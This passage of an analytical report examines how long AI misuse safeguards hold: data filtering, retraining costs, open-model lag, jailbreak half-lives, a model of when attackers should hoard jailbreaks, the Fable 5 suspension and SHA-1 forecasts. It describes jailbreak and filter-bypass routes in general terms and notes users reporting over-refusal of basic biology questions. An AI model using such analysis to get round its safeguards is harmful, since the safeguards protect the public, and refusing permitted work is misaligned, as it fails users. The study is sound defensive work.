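But a model that never learned about a subject in training can still answer questions about it when given the relevant text. The researchers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to generate 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Adding the scrambling method prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. Attackers who have found the right papers could simply read them, as the researchers point out, so the model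 helps them less. It could still help a novice who has the papers but can't understand them.

The results also cover only small models, and the multiple-choice test measured knowledge related to biological threats, not the ability to build a weapon. Larger models learn more from each example, so an attacker might need less text to restore the missing knowledge, and a developer might have to filter more thoroughly.

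Casper and colleagues report that filtering has had mixed results elsewhere, with little success for narrow scientific topics or for general tendencies such as toxicity. OpenAI found one form of filtering ineffective in its open-weight gpt-oss models. This is consistent with the company's report that versions retrained for harmful uses stayed below its threshold for high capability, since a model can stay below that threshold for reasons unrelated to filtering. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can work in cybersecurity, where harmful skills overlap heavily with useful ones.

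### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese AI company Moonshot removed cyber-related material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and reinforcement learning tasks before releasing the model's weights (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). The company said it did not want to release open weights that would push the limits of cyber capability.

Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts and gave both versions its own test of finding and exploiting software flaws. The scores appear in Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*:

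| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (the predecessor) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the filtering | 90.5% |

The filtering doubled the model's failure rate on the tasks, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept five-sixths of the unfiltered model's improvement over K3. Moonshot had tried to preserve general coding skill, and a model that writes and debugs software well can use much of the same skill to break it.

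This filtering also came later in training than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in the training that followed, so anything the base had already learned about hacking was still there. Moonshot's scores measure what the released model can do, not how much retraining would restore the missing 9.5 points.

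For an attacker choosing among open models, the filtering made even less difference than the scores suggest. By Moonshot's own count, DeepSeek's model solved more of the tasks, so an attacker could use that one instead. A single developer's filtering can raise the cost of the cheapest route only if no other open model offers the same capability.

### Training from scratch as a ceiling

Even a far better safeguard than these couldn't make misuse cost more than training an equally capable model without the safeguard, because an attacker could train that model instead. Some people who work on biosecurity argue from this limit that tamper resistance can only delay misuse.

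Evo 2 is a genetic model whose developers left certain viruses out of its training data. Training it cost an estimated $10 million, and with a perfect safeguard, restoring the missing knowledge would cost just as much. But each year a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing, and better methods cut the computing needed for a given performance to about a third. The cost of an equivalent model therefore falls by a factor of about 4.2 a year. The original forecast was that it would drop below $100,000 in about four years and below $10,000 in about six, but at this rate it would take about 3.2 and 4.8 years.

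A newer estimate of progress in training methods implies even earlier dates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combines results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. Among leading models, better methods added 0.297 points a year without extra computing. Within three families of Llama models, multiplying the computing by *e* (about 2.7) added 0.168 points on average. A year of better methods therefore raised capability as much as multiplying the computing by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. For the models with the most efficient methods, rather than the most capable models, the figure was about 9.

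The table applies these rates to a model that costs $10 million to train today. Each yearly factor includes the 1.4× gain from hardware.

| Progress in methods per year | Cost falls each year by a factor of | Below $100,000 after | Below $10,000 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 13.7 years | 20.5 years |
| 3× (the original argument) | 4.2 | 3.2 years | 4.8 years |
| 6× (Ho and colleagues' central estimate) | 8.4 | 2.2 years | 3.2 years |
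| 9× (most efficient methods) | 12.6 | 1.8 years | 2.7 years |
| 50× (the top of their range) | 70 | 1.1 years | 1.6 years |

The range is wide because the three Llama families give different results. Two of them imply gains of 4× and 5× a year, while Llama 3.1 implies 20×. Ho and colleagues doubt the 20× result but have no firm reason to exclude it. Without it, the newer estimate is only slightly higher than the older 3×. They also assume that methods improve equally fast at every scale, which they lacked the data to test, and an attacker with $10,000 would work at a far smaller scale than the companies whose models they studied. The estimates are also for general language models, and progress on genetic models like Evo 2 may be faster or slower.

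The most an attacker would have to spend may be less than the cost of the original training run, because the attacker needs only the part of the model's learning that is useful for the harm. If the developer has also published the base model, the version from before it was taught to follow instructions and refuse, an attacker can get around refusal training by starting from that version. *Token Buncher* puts the compute needed to teach a base model to follow instructions at 500 to 2,560 GPU-hours, or about $1,500 to $7,700 at $3 an hour. Making the refusals more tamper-resistant could not raise the attacker's cost above that.

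### How much margin a safeguard needs

Since costs fall, a safeguard that is expensive enough today may not be in three years. The biosecurity argument turns this into a rule. To keep an attacker with a given budget out for a given time, the cost of undoing the safeguard today must exceed

budget × (yearly factor by which the cost falls)^years

For a budget of $10,000 and three years, an annual factor of 4.2 gives $10,000 × 4.2³, or about $741,000. Hardware gains alone give a factor of 1.4 and a result of about $27,000.

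The argument is wrong to apply the factor of 4.2 to everything, because the right factor depends on what the attacker is doing. The threefold yearly gain from better methods measures how much less computing it takes to train a new model that matches an old one. An attacker who wants to alter the old model can't use most of those gains, because that model's size and design are fixed. For example, Moonshot says that Kimi K3's architecture delivers 2.5 times as much capability per unit of computing, according to The Decoder. That makes it cheaper to build a new model that matches an older one, but not to retrain the older one.

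Retraining methods improve too, so a yearly factor of 1.4 is probably too low for alteration. The history in *Badllama 3* suggests large gains between 2022 and 2024, but an unknown share came from the switch to smaller models. If better retraining methods halved the cost each year on top of the hardware gains, the factor would be 2.8, and undoing the safeguard would have to cost about $220,000 today.

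It is more accurate to check the two routes separately. For a budget of $10,000 and three years, both of these conditions have to hold:

- Undoing the safeguard must cost more than about $27,000 today, or $220,000 if retraining methods improve as fast as in the example.
- Training an equivalent model must cost more than about $741,000 today, or $5.9 million at the central estimate of Ho and colleagues.

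At $10 million, Evo 2 meets the second condition in either form, so a safeguard on it might need to cost only $27,000 to undo, not $741,000. It would fail the condition at the 9× rate, which requires $20 million. The smaller models in *Deep Ignorance* can't meet the second condition, since training one from scratch costs at most about $184,000. Safeguards on a model that cheap, however good, can't keep out an attacker with $10,000 for three years unless methods improve much more slowly than any of these central estimates.

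### Whether larger models are harder to alter

The most dangerous models will probably be much larger than 7 billion parameters, which could make their safeguards more expensive to undo. The biosecurity argument expresses this as a power law:

C = C₀ × (N/N₀)^k

Here C₀ is the cost of removing the safeguard from a model with N₀ parameters, and C is the cost for a model with N parameters. If *k* is 1, removing the safeguard from a model ten times as large costs ten times as much. If *k* is 0.5, it costs about three times as much, and if *k* is 2, 100 times as much.

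The table gives the value of *k* at which a safeguard would hold for three years against an attacker with a $10,000 budget, given different starting costs of removing it from a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Cost at 7 billion parameters | 70 billion, factor 1.4 | 700 billion, factor 1.4 | 70 billion, factor 4.2 | 700 billion, factor 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| $1,000 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
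| $10,000 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

The $200 row uses the published cost estimate for the attack that failed to undo the filtering. Undoing the filtering costs more, so the values of *k* in that row are too pessimistic. The columns for a factor of 4.2 are also too pessimistic, because they are based on the assumption that better ways of building new models reduce the cost of altering old ones by the same factor.

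The value of *k* is unknown. The computing needed for each training step rises roughly in proportion to the model's size, so *k* is 1 if larger models withstand the same number of steps and exceeds 1 only if they withstand more. There is reason to expect them to withstand fewer, since larger models learn from fewer examples and are better at working out missing facts from related ones. With *k* at 1 and a starting cost of $200, undoing the safeguard on a model of 700 billion parameters would cost $20,000, less than the $27,000 required. On a model the size of Kimi K3 it would cost $80,000, which is enough if only hardware improves but not if retraining methods also double in efficiency each year.

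A developer could estimate *k* with a fairly simple experiment, by applying the same filtering to models of several sizes and recording how many GPU-hours it takes to restore the missing knowledge to each.

### How far open models trail

Most attackers will never need to alter a protected model or train their own, because a company may publish an equally capable model with weaker safeguards first. For general-purpose language models, such a release usually takes months.

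| Measured by | Date | Subject | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2025 | General | About 12 months |
| AISI | 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average since January |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
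| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | About 3 months |

The first figure, from the research organisation Epoch AI, appears in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Epoch AI later reported an average of four months on the same index, which suggests the gap narrowed considerably. Mozilla published its figure in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

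*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the newest figure. It counts the days from when a closed model that matched the open model's score first became publicly available to when the open model's weights were released. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 it was still the best open model, and its lag had grown to 93 days because 29 days had passed. The lag is therefore shortest on release day and grows until the next good open model arrives. In Raschka's figures, the lag at release has not narrowed steadily. It was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, and 175 days for Amazon's Ergo in December 2026.

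In cybersecurity, how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends heavily on the test. AISI found that GLM-5.2 did about as well on short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, but on long simulated attacks against a network it only matched a model from nearly seven months earlier. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reaches the longer figure for GLM-5.3 using Epoch AI's cyber index, and *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) presented that figure as current on October 23. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after that, so the gap may have narrowed.

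Once an open model catches up, it is cheap to use. AISI found that one long simulated attack, at the developers' advertised prices, cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. Attackers who run a model on their own machines to avoid monitoring would pay for the machines instead.

An average lag is also a poor guide to any particular capability. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict when open models will match the April 2026 jump in cyber skill by two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3 came close to the leading closed models on popular general benchmarks that July. But in the government tests that TechInformed describes, it did not gain full control of the target program in any of 41 tasks involving flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, while the strongest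 closed models succeeded in 20 on average. Until an open model could do the same, an attacker who needed that skill had to get past a hosted model's safeguards.

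## How long a safeguard or a jailbreak lasts

If open models take four to seven months to match a hosted model's capability, the hosted model's safeguards need to hold for at least that long to protect the capability throughout the delay.

A jailbreak's half-life is the time after which it has a 50% chance of still working. A jailbreak with a half-life of six months has a 25% chance of still working after a year. A safeguard's durability is how long it keeps the cost of the cheapest known attack above a stated level, so durability depends on the level.

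Blocking jailbreaks quickly shortens how long each one lasts, but it doesn't make the next one harder to find. Suppose it costs $20,000 to find a jailbreak for a hosted model, and the developer wants attacks to cost at least $1,000. On day 100 somebody posts a jailbreak that anyone can copy for less than that, and on day 110 the provider blocks it. The safeguard lasted 100 days and the public jailbreak lasted 10. If the provider had blocked it within an hour, the safeguard would still have failed on day 100, and someone could still find another jailbreak on day 111.

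### Detection and repair

Since experts keep finding jailbreaks, a hosted model's protection depends on how quickly its provider notices and blocks them. If malicious users find λ jailbreaks a month on average, and each works for an average of *L* months, the chance that none is working at a given moment is

e^(−λ*L*)

The formula assumes that discoveries are independent and arrive at a steady rate. With one discovery a month and 18 days from discovery to repair, the model is free of working jailbreaks about 55% of the time. If the provider needs only three days, the figure rises to 90%. But if each jailbreak also goes unnoticed for three months before the 18 days of repair begin, the figure is about 3%, so repairing quickly helps little when detection is slow.

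Companies publish almost nothing about either delay. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that policymakers and the public cannot see how quickly vendors respond. They propose an independent clearing house that would publish how long fixes take for each model. In their experience, developers set their own timetables for updates and don't guarantee that they will act on a report. Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

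Two cases give upper limits on repair times. Anthropic had reviewed the reported bypass of Fable 5 by June 12, 2026, and had a new classifier ready by June 30, so the repair took at most about 18 days once the company knew of the problem. According to OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), four private red-teaming organisations began work on June 3 and OpenAI dealt with everything they found before the July launch, which gives a limit of about five weeks. Both companies were under unusual pressure, Anthropic to restore a suspended product and OpenAI to release a new one, so neither case shows how long a company takes to fix a problem from a routine report.

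OpenAI also searched for jailbreaks automatically, using more than 700,000 GPU-hours (measured in the equivalent of Nvidia's A100 chip). At $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $1 million. It tested the best universal jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks:

| GPT-5.6 Sol | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.6% |
| With the jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.0% |
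| With the jailbreak, original safeguards on | 10.0% |
| With the jailbreak, improved safeguards on | 0% |

The jailbreak barely affected the model's skill, so nearly all of the protection came from the blocking. The repair completely stopped this particular attack.

AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of testing, often within hours. Some kept working throughout long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. OpenAI reproduced the reported jailbreaks and worked to block them before launch, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

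In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned a universal jailbreak that had obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, but they did not say when it was found. It may be one of those AISI found before the launch, so it is not good evidence that the safeguards weakened after release.

AISI also had help that criminals would lack. OpenAI let AISI's testers read the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations, see the exact wording of its policies and learn immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An outsider might need far longer than a few hours. In July, FAR.AI tested the same model without such help, using only attacks fixed in advance, and found no universal jailbreak.

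The previous model, GPT-5.5, had gone through a similar cycle. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem stopped AISI from checking the final version. OpenAI reports that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. Expert testers with inside access still needed only hours, so the time they needed did not increase by a comparable amount.

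Outside such tests, developers detect jailbreaks through monitoring and reports from people who find them. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases in a deliberately difficult test set. Anthropic began keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, a change it says had real downsides with customers. After the suspension, Anthropic also announced a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

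A jailbreak that one company has blocked may still work on another company's model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the confidentiality agreements in OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programmes don't clearly allow a participant to warn a second company. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged for its members to share such information, but outsiders can't tell how much the members use the arrangement.

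### When an attacker would wait

Half-lives also affect when an attacker uses a jailbreak. Using one makes it easier for the provider to notice, so an attacker might save it for a more capable model. The 2026 essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* gives a small mathematical model of this choice.

Let *h* be the jailbreak's half-life in months and Δ the number of months the attacker waits. The chance that the jailbreak still works is then 2^(−Δ/*h*). Let τ be the number of months in which AI capability doubles. The essay assumes that each doubling adds one unit of value, so a working jailbreak is worth 1 today, 2 after one doubling and 3 after two. The expected value of waiting is the chance of survival multiplied by the value on survival:

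U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/*h*) × (1 + Δ/τ)

To find the best delay, differentiate with respect to Δ:

U′(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/*h*) × [1/τ − (ln 2/*h*) × (1 + Δ/τ)]

The first factor is always positive, so the slope is zero when the bracket is zero. Solving for Δ gives

Δ* = *h*/ln 2 − τ

If the answer is negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak at once. Waiting pays only when *h* exceeds τ × ln 2.

The essay uses 4.3 months for τ. The research organisation METR measured this as the recent doubling time for the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete. At that rate, waiting is worthwhile if the half-life is longer than about three months. With a half-life of six months, the best delay is 6/0.693 − 4.3, or about 4.4 months.

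| Half-life | Best delay | Chance it still works | Expected value (using it today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | None | 100% | 1.0 |
| 3 months | About a day | 99% | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 |
| 60 months | 82 months | 39% | 7.8 |

If attackers are hoarding jailbreaks, the attacks that researchers and providers see are weaker than the best ones in existence. The best-defended cost counts only known attacks, so it would overstate what the best-equipped attackers have to spend. The essay adds that some skilled people haven't tried jailbreaking because current models are too weak to be useful to them. They could bring better attacks once the models improve, even if nobody is hoarding jailbreaks now.

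The delays in the table make hoarding look more attractive than it is. At a half-life of six months, waiting raises the expected value by only 22% and leaves the attacker with a 40% chance of getting nothing. An attacker who needs money now, or who doubts the estimate of *h*, has little reason to wait.

The formula also assumes that the attacker either uses the jailbreak now or saves it for later, although a careful attacker may be able to do both. Suppose one use today is worth 1 and carries a probability *q* that the provider notices and blocks the jailbreak. At a half-life of six months, waiting is worth 1.22, while using the jailbreak now and keeping it for later is worth 1 + (1 − *q*) × 1.22, which is more unless *q* is above 82%. At a half-life of five years, the threshold falls to about 13%. Waiting therefore makes sense mainly for jailbreaks that would last for years, or for uses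 that the provider is almost certain to notice.

The essay describes it as reasonably likely that well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but offers no direct evidence. Talos found no sophisticated jailbreaks in the hackers' files it examined, though a disciplined group saving one would be unlikely to leave its records exposed online.

#### How value grows

The best delay also depends on the assumption that each doubling of capability adds the same amount of value. If each doubling instead doubled the value, the expected value would be 2^(Δ/τ − Δ/*h*), and an attacker would wait forever if the jailbreak's half-life were above 4.3 months and not wait at all if it were shorter. If the current model can already do everything the attacker needs, waiting adds no value.

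A jailbreak's value may also jump when a model first becomes able to complete some valuable task. An attacker who expects this in six months, and whose jailbreak has a half-life of six months, should wait if a working jailbreak would then earn more than twice what it can earn today.

A saved jailbreak can also lose its value without anyone blocking it, if open models or other tools begin to offer the same help freely. Anthropic's draft severity scale allows for this by rating a jailbreak against the tools available at the time. In cybersecurity, an attacker who waits a year for a better model may find that an open model released in the meantime can do the original job.

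#### Rivals and zero-days

Another person may find the same jailbreak and expose it. The essay includes this risk in *h*, but the number of rivals has a large effect. If several independent events could each end a jailbreak's life, their rates add up:

1/*h* = 1/*h*₁ + 1/*h*₂ + …

Suppose a jailbreak has a half-life of 12 months from the provider's own improvements alone, and each rival working on the same flaw would independently expose it with a half-life of 12 months. One rival reduces the combined half-life to six months and the attacker's best delay before using the jailbreak from 13 months to 4.4. With three rivals, the half-life is three months and the attacker should use the jailbreak almost immediately. Hoarding is therefore most plausible for unusual jailbreaks that few other people could find.

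Software security has a much longer record of how long flaws go undiscovered. A zero-day is a software flaw that attackers can exploit before its maker knows about it, and some governments and companies stockpile them. The essay cites an estimate by Ablon and Bogart, of the research organisation RAND, that the median zero-day lasts about five years before someone discovers and discloses it. At a constant rate of loss, a stockpile with that median would shrink by about 13% a year.

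For a lifetime of five years, the formula gives a best delay of almost seven years, but jailbreaks on hosted models probably don't last nearly that long. An AI provider receives every prompt and can search its records for attacks, while a software maker usually can't see what happens on its customers' machines. AI companies also replace their leading models every few months, whereas old software stays in use for years. Downloaded weights are more like old software, and a jailbreak that works on an unchanged copy will always work on it. But that copy never becomes more capable, so an attacker gains nothing by waiting.

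### From one release to the next

An attacker who is waiting for a better model needs the jailbreak to still work on that model, which often comes with new safeguards. The formula treats the risk of the jailbreak failing as constant from month to month, but much of that risk may fall on release day.

The best count of survivors comes from 0DIN, a bounty programme that pays researchers for jailbreaks and tests each new model against its whole catalogue. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports how many of them worked on three successive Anthropic models:

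| Model | Catalogued jailbreaks that worked | Change from previous model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 130 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91 | −30% |
| Claude Fable 5 | At least 11 | Up to −88% |

If the 11 jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5 were all among the 91 that worked on Opus 4.8, a jailbreak had about a 12% chance of surviving the move. At those odds, an attacker would gain on average by waiting for the new model only if it were more than eight times as useful as the old one. Waiting was far less risky at the previous release, when up to 70% of the jailbreaks survived, so a single half-life fitted to both releases would describe neither well.

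The counts have several weaknesses. 0DIN doesn't say whether its catalogue grew between tests, or how many harmful requests a jailbreak had to unlock to be counted. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished testing, so the true number for that model may be higher. Catalogued jailbreaks have also already been reported, which makes them easier for a provider to train against. Jailbreaks that attackers keep secret may therefore survive more often.

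A jailbreak can also keep working on a developer's next model. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) took a DeepSeek-V3.2 jailbreak from social media and tried it unchanged on that model's successor, V4-Pro. It succeeded on every harmful request in their test, which covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and other terrorism. The work took about 15 minutes. Two other attacks, which took about 45 and 150 minutes, each succeeded on 99.6% of requests.

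V4-Pro had refused all the same requests when the researchers asked directly, so it would have scored perfectly on a simple refusal test. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. An attacker who had saved the V3.2 jailbreak could have used it on V4-Pro, a better model, at no extra cost.

Nobody can patch downloaded copies, but Struppek and colleagues ran their attacks through DeepSeek's own interface. The jailbreak still worked there because DeepSeek had not blocked its text, although it could have. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* assumes that defenders learn from each new attack, but acknowledges that this may be false for some models. The assumption is clearly false for V4-Pro.

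Grok 4.5 resisted FAR.AI's biology attacks better than its predecessor did, but was about as weak in the other subjects. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, reports further work on biology in Grok 4.6. It says Grok 4.6 was the only model to score above 50% both on refusing disguised hazardous tasks and on completing routine biological work. This result is self-reported and comes from a refusal test, so it doesn't show how Grok 4.6 would fare against a determined attacker. A jailbreak's half-life on Grok has depended on whether it concerned biology, so a single figure for the model would hide the difference.

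### The suspension of Fable 5

Fable 5 launched on June 9, 2026, and stayed in public use for three days. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, AISI and several private organisations tested its safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic still predicted that someone would probably find one eventually. It aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to shut down successful attacks quickly.

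According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times, and a source close to the company said officials had not objected. On the evening of June 11, Amazon called officials about a report in which its researchers described getting past the safeguards. At least five other companies contacted the administration that evening or the next morning. A spokesperson for Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, would not discuss what Amazon had told the government.

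Accounts of June 12 differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take the model down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The export-control order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

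Hall, writing four days later, attributes the order to a different jailbreak, which a well-known researcher had published online. Anthropic and Axios, which were closer to the events, both attribute it to Amazon's report. SecurityWeek journalist Kovacs reported Anthropic's reply to one public claim of a jailbreak. The company said some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information available elsewhere.

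#### The government's case

The government never published its evidence, so its case is known mainly through unnamed sources. One official told Axios that no other model posed the same threat because none reached the level of Mythos, the more capable line of models on which Fable 5 was based. A person familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that the government would not have issued the order if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

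Anthropic's own claims give this concern some weight. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model and nearly all human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws, so a bypass that gave access to even part of that ability could be serious. Officials who had learned of the bypass a day earlier couldn't know how much further it might go. Anthropic had also promised to detect and stop successful attacks quickly, but according to public accounts, Amazon found this one.

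#### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the finding as a narrow potential jailbreak that had exposed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. The company objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people on these grounds, and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases by leading developers. It supported a power to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

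Weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, later matched Fable 5's results in Anthropic's tests. Even the small Haiku 4.5 matched the one demonstration of an exploit. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. She considered the government's response far out of proportion to the report.

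The public evidence favours Anthropic on the harm actually demonstrated, because a result that a much weaker model can reproduce gives an attacker almost nothing new. But Anthropic's comparison covered only the outputs in Amazon's report, and a technique can do more than its first demonstration shows. Anthropic says this technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but there is no published test that outsiders can use to check that claim.

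#### Repair and return

On June 26 the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the negotiations had brought "significant progress", according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained its new classifier, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

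The repair also made the model less useful to some users, who complained within days that it refused basic biology questions and had become more restrictive about coding. Anthropic had expected more false alarms and said it would work to reduce them.

How long the safeguards lasted depends on what counts as a failure. By the strictest standard, that no known jailbreak should work, they failed on the first day, when 0DIN got 11 to work. They lasted about two days if a failure is any bypass that reached the model's cyber abilities, the standard that seems to have influenced the government. By Anthropic's standard, they still held at the end of June because nobody had reported a universal jailbreak. On August 3, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still mentioned only an alleged narrow jailbreak.

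This record is short, even by Anthropic's standard. By August 3, Fable 5 had been open to the public for about 36 days, not counting the suspension. If nobody had found a universal jailbreak in that time and the risk was the same every day, a half-life under about eight days is unlikely, because safeguards with a half-life that short would have less than a 5% chance of lasting 36 days. The half-life could still be far shorter than the time an open model needs to catch up. Ruling out a half-life under five months with the same confidence would take about 22 months without a universal jailbreak, and at the recent pace an open model would have caught up long before then.

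## Whether attack costs can be forecast

A record as short as Fable 5's can't show how long a safeguard will last, so a developer that needs to know what an attack will cost next year has to forecast it. "Jailbreaks will get cheaper" is no help, because some attack on some model gets cheaper every year. The 75% estimate that jailbreaking would remain "at most a moderate obstacle" is hard to score, because "moderate" has no agreed meaning. A forecast that people can use, and later check, has to name:

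- the cost it predicts (fixed-system, best-defended or cheapest-route)
- the attacker's skill, tools and access
- the harm, as an exact set of tasks with a standard of success
- the date
- who will measure the result, and how they will score the forecast

Here are two questions that meet these conditions, with dates and thresholds chosen only as examples:

- *Best-defended cost.* AISI picks the hosted model released in the first half of 2027 that it considers best protected against biological misuse. It gives three of its experts ordinary accounts, public tools and 100 working hours in total. By September 30, 2027, will they find a jailbreak that gets real answers to at least 75% of a fixed set of 72 harmful requests?
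- *Cheapest-route cost.* In December 2027, AISI and CAISI give five professional programmers with no jailbreaking experience $1,000 each for fees and computing, and let them use any hosted or open-weight model. Within a month, will any of them gain full control of the target program in at least 20 of the 41 Chrome tasks that government testers gave Kimi K3?

Each forecasting question limits the attacking team's time and money, so it can be settled even if the team finds nothing. The forecaster answers with a probability *p*. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, is (*p* − 1)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25, so a forecasting method has to average less than that to be worth using.

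### The price of breaking SHA-1

Cryptographers have published dollar forecasts for attacks, and some are now old enough to check against what happened. SHA-1 is a hash function, a procedure that turns any file into a short fingerprint, which software uses to check that nobody has altered the file. A collision is a pair of different files with the same fingerprint, which lets a forger swap one for the other. In 2012 nobody had publicly produced a SHA-1 collision, but the cryptographer Marc Stevens had worked out an attack that should produce one. Jesse Walker of Intel estimated the attack's cost in a calculation reprinted in Schneier on Security's *When Will We See Collisions for SHA-1?* (2012).

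Walker assumed that the attack needed 2^60 SHA-1 operations of about 2^14 processor cycles each, or 2^74 cycles in total. A server delivered about 2^61 cycles a year, so the attack needed 2^13, or about 8,000, server-years. At roughly $350 a server-year, it would cost $2.77 million. Walker then assumed that a dollar would buy twice as much computing every 18 months, which lowered the projected cost to $700,000 by 2015, $173,000 by 2018 and $43,000 by 2021.

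Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues published a real collision in February 2017, in *The first collision for full SHA-1*. The table compares later figures with Walker's trend, whose values for 2017 and 2020 are filled in using the same rate of decline.

| Year | Walker's trend | Later figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $700,000 | $75,000–$120,000 (new estimate) | 6 to 9 times too high |
| 2017 | $275,000 | $110,000–$560,000 (main phase of the real attack) | Between 2.5 times too high and 2 times too low |
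| 2020 | $69,000 | $11,000 (estimate) | 6 times too high |

The 2017 range covers the same computing rented in two ways, for $110,000 by waiting for spare capacity or $560,000 at list prices. Both figures leave out a preliminary phase that made up about a fifth of the work. The researchers were also lucky, since the main phase would normally have taken about 2.5 times as long. They calculate that luck and equipment alone could have made the total effort vary across a sevenfold range, so a forecast of a single attack can't reasonably be expected to be much more precise than that.

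Schneier on Security's *SHA-1 Collision Found* (2017) called the 2012 estimate "pretty accurate". The estimate was accurate for 2017 because large errors cancelled. Walker assumed that software needed 16,000 cycles for each operation, and within about an hour a commenter pointed out that it needed only some 300. The speeds that Stevens and colleagues measured imply about 220, so Walker's assumption made the attack look roughly 70 times too expensive. Two other errors together made it look about 90 times too cheap. The real collision took almost nine times as many operations as Walker assumed, and another commenter noted that the server Amazon rented at Walker's price had perhaps a tenth of the power of the one in the calculation.

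By 2020 the trend gave too high a price because people had found better methods. Leurent and Peyrin, in *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, cut the computation for a collision about elevenfold on the same graphics card. Without that improvement, their $11,000 price for a collision would have been about $124,000, nearly twice Walker's figure instead of a sixth of it. They also carried out a stronger attack, where the attacker chooses how both files begin. They estimated its price at $45,000 but paid $75,000, because rental prices were higher at the time and they used some of the rented time to tune the attack.

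Overestimating the cost of an attack is more dangerous for a defender than underestimating it, and Walker's trend overestimated it in 2015 and 2020. Walker had warned that this might happen, since the calculation left out graphics processors and any progress in attack methods, and had advised people to start replacing SHA-1 at once. That advice would have been right even if the dollar figure had been wrong by a factor of ten. The 2015 estimate almost immediately led an industry body to withdraw a proposal to keep issuing website certificates based on SHA-1.

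### Planning without a point forecast

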